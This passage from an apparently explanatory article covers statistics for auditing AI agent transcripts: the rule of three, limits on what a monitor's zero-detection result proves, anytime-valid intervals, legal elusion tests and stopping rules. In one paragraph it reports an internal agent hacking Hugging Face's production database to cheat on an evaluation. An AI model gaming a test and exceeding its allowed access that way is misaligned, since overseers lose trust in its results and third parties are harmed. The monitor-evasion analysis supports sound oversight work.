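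The limits are much weaker for the low-scoring group in the 8,000/2,000 plan. If the team finds nothing in 2,000 of the group's 1,980,000 segments, up to 0.15% of the group, or 2,970 segments, could still be harmful, even with perfect reviewers. The true number is 18, and the team would need to read about 300,000 segments without finding any harm to bring the limit down to that.

The chance that the true number is below a 95% limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team believed before the search. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* makes this kind of calculation for polio in Nigeria, combining the absence of reported cases with the chance that surveillance would have detected any. Suppose an oversight team thinks its 10,000 transcripts contain either 15 harmful ones or none. If it thought these equally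 likely before the search, the clean search above leaves a 5% chance that the 15 are there. If it was 90% sure beforehand that they were there, the chance is still 31%.

### A zero from a monitor that read everything

When a monitor reads the whole archive, $n$ is the archive's size, so a rate of $3/(np)$ corresponds to roughly $3/p$ harmful transcripts, however large the archive is. If the monitor's misses are independent, it misses all $m$ harmful transcripts with probability $(1-p)^m$. The table gives the largest $m$ for which this probability is at least 5%.

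| Detection probability | Harmful transcripts that could remain after a zero |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | No limit |

A monitor's misses are often not independent, because it may detect every case of one kind of harm and no case of another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it can detect a new kind of harm. There is then a 10% chance that it will find no cases, however many there are, so finding none cannot support any 95% upper limit on the number of cases.

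OpenAI's count of zero at its highest alert level has this limitation. To turn the zero into a bound, OpenAI would have to report how often its monitor gives the highest grade to conduct that deserves it, because a severe attack that the monitor detects but grades as moderate leaves the count at zero. If the monitor gave the highest grade to 80% of realistic test attacks, and misses were independent, the zero would put an upper bound of one on the number of real attacks of those kinds in the monitored traffic.

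The number of test attacks also matters, because the rule of three applies to the monitor's misses too. A monitor that catches all 30 of its test attacks could have a miss rate of nearly 10%, and one that catches all of only five could have a miss rate of 45%. OpenAI's monitor caught every case that employees had reported, so the number of those cases would also be useful. GovAI's requests cover most of these figures. OpenAI would also need to describe the 0.1% of traffic that is unmonitored, which the count of zero does not cover.

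The zero result also covers only five months. Later in 2026, Transluce mentioned that an internal OpenAI agent had recently hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Other published zeros are hard to interpret for simpler reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. Neither number of trials can be used directly in the rule of three. A reported "0%" may also include some failures, because four failures in 1,000 runs round to 0%.

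### Checking the results along the way

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the team fixes its sample size in advance. Suppose exactly 0.1% of the transcripts in a very large archive are harmful. A team plans to read 3,000 random transcripts and claim that the rate is below 0.1% if it finds no harmful ones. It will make this false claim 5% of the time, as intended.

If the team finds one case and keeps reading, the ordinary 95% limit becomes about $4.7/n$, so it can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 if it reaches 4,700 readings without a second find. With two finds it can make the claim at 6,300 readings, and with three at about 7,800. Each of these points gives the team another chance to stop when it happens to have found few cases, and together they raise the chance of a false claim from 5% to about 11%. If the team could keep reading forever, it would eventually be certain to make a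 false claim.

An *anytime-valid* interval avoids this problem. The team calculates a new interval after each reading, and there is at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The team can therefore check the interval as often as it likes and stop at any time. Rules that end a review once the estimates settle, like one of ACORN's, don't guarantee this.

One way to build these intervals is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each transcript will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if 0.1% of transcripts were harmful. If the odds are fair, no strategy gives the gambler more than a 5% chance of *ever* reaching $20. So if the gambler reaches $20 at any point, the team can reject a rate of 0.1% or higher.

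A gambler who stakes everything on "harmless" each time reaches $20 after about 3,000 clean readings, the same number the rule of three gives, but loses all the money on a single harmful transcript. A more cautious strategy wins half as much on each clean reading and loses only half its money on a harmful transcript. If the gambler puts 50 cents into each strategy, the team needs about 3,500 clean readings to reach $20, or about 8,800 readings if one of the transcripts is harmful. A team that had planned from the start to allow one harmful transcript would need only 4,700 readings, because it would have given up the freedom to stop at any time.

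*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) combines this betting method with machine labels. Language models first judge every item. The method then gives each item a probability of human review, which is higher where human labels are harder to predict and never falls below a fixed minimum. It divides each human label by that probability, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The intervals remain valid even if the models are biased or share blind spots, because validity depends only on the random choice of items for review.

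In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated what share of news headlines contained misinformation. The method needed 616 human labels on average, compared with 742 for the best competing method, to produce an interval ten percentage points wide. Its narrowest interval, at the end of the test, was about 7.6 points wide.

Misinformation made up 55% of those headlines, and the targets in the other tests were between 50% and 62%, so none of the tests involved rare events. Intervals for rare harm should be narrower in percentage points, because nearly all the labels are the same, but an interval from 0% to 1% would still allow for as many as 100 harmful transcripts in the running example. If the models confidently classified nearly every transcript as harmless, most of the archive would have the minimum chance of review. A harmful transcript found in that part of the archive would have a very large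 weight, as in the 8,000/2,000 plan.

### Elusion tests in court

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In an *elusion test*, they draw a random sample of the documents their search left out and use it to estimate what share of those documents is relevant.

*City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018) concerned the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The two sides had agreed to search by keyword, but the company objected that an elusion test would be too expensive. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the test reasonable and proportionate to the stakes, and noted that the company had given no evidence of the cost. It described the number of missed documents as a "known unknown" that a random sample could reveal.

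The proposed sample was about 2,400 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. A sample of that size can show that a search missed a large share of the relevant documents, but it is poor at detecting rare ones. Even if it contains no relevant documents, a pile of one million discarded documents could still hold 1,250 relevant ones. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn fan in which a sample of 2,397 discarded documents contained two relevant ones. A later targeted query of the same pile turned up 28.

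In the running example, a random sample of 2,400 segments from the low-scoring group would have a 2% chance of including any harm. If the monitor had been useless and left all 60 harmful segments in that group, the chance would still be only 7%. A clean elusion test would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the monitor worked.

The alternative is to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found, but this takes even more reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an example that needs about 385 relevant documents in a random sample, which means sampling 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. At the running example's rate of 0.2%, the sample would need more than 190,000 transcripts, 19 times the size of the archive. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample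 Size* that this burden is one reason practitioners increasingly prefer elusion tests. But in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, ACEDS warns that an elusion test alone can make recall look too high, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well.

Repeating the test makes a team more likely to stop because of a lucky sample, as Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. In a common procedure, the team stops if the elusion sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, it uses the sample to retrain its search tool, searches further and tests again. If a bad search has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the extra searching does not improve it, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

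Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this bias. Before the search begins, the team draws a random sample that contains some relevant documents and sets it aside. The team stops once the search has independently found enough of the relevant documents in that sample. To be 95% confident of finding at least 80% of all relevant documents, the search must find all 14 if the sample contains 14 relevant documents, or 28 if it contains 30. Larger samples usually reduced the total amount of reading, because the search could stop sooner. For very rare harm, even the smallest useful sample is too large. In the running example, a team would have to read about 70% of the archive to get 14 harmful transcripts by random sampling.

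### When another reading is not worth its cost

A team could keep lowering its limit until it had read everything, so it also needs a reason to stop. Another reading is worthwhile if

$$c < \theta p V$$

where $c$ is the cost of the reading, $\theta p$ is the chance that it finds harm, and $V$ is the value of the further harm that a find would prevent. Suppose a reading takes one minute and costs $1, and reviewers recognise 60% of harmful segments.

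| Where the next segment comes from | Chance of a find | A find must prevent at least |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 1% | 1 in 790 | $790 |
| Whole archive at random | 1 in 56,000 | $56,000 |
| Low-scoring group | 1 in 183,000 | $183,000 |

If finding a case prevents $50,000 of harm on average, the team should keep reading the top-scoring group, even beyond its present budget, and has no reason to search the low-scoring group for cases. It may still sample that group to estimate prevalence or to deter misconduct. The value of finding a case also changes during the search. Once the team finds the first of the twelve linked transcripts, it can repair the shared cause, so finding the other eleven prevents less harm.

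A real team has to estimate these chances, and the 95% limit is a poor estimate. After 2,000 clean readings in the low-scoring group, the limit on the chance of a find is 1 in 667, which would make further reading seem worthwhile if a find prevented just $667 of harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions in this way, and recommend a realistic starting estimate instead. For example, if earlier audits had produced one find in 100,000 low-scoring readings, the team could add the 2,000 clean readings and estimate the chance at 1 in 102,000.

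A team may also need to decide when to declare a problem fixed. The same decision arises in eradicating invasive species. *Invasive species eradication* criticises the popular rule of waiting two years without a sighting because it ignores the costs of stopping too early or too late. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* instead adds the cost of monitoring to the expected cost of wrongly declaring eradication, and stops in the month when the total is lowest.

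Suppose a team has repaired a faulty instruction but thinks there is a 20% chance the harm continues. A month of checks costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of catching the harm if it is still happening. Wrongly declaring the problem fixed would cost $1 million.

| Clean months before stopping | Chance that the harm continues | Monitoring cost plus expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $200,000 |
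| 2 | 5.9% | $79,000 |
| 3 | 3.0% | $60,000 |
| 4 | 1.5% | $55,000 |
| 5 | 0.8% | $58,000 |

The team should stop after four months of checks that find no harm. If each month's checks had only a 20% chance of catching the harm, the team should wait for seven such months, and there would still be a 5% chance that the harm was continuing.
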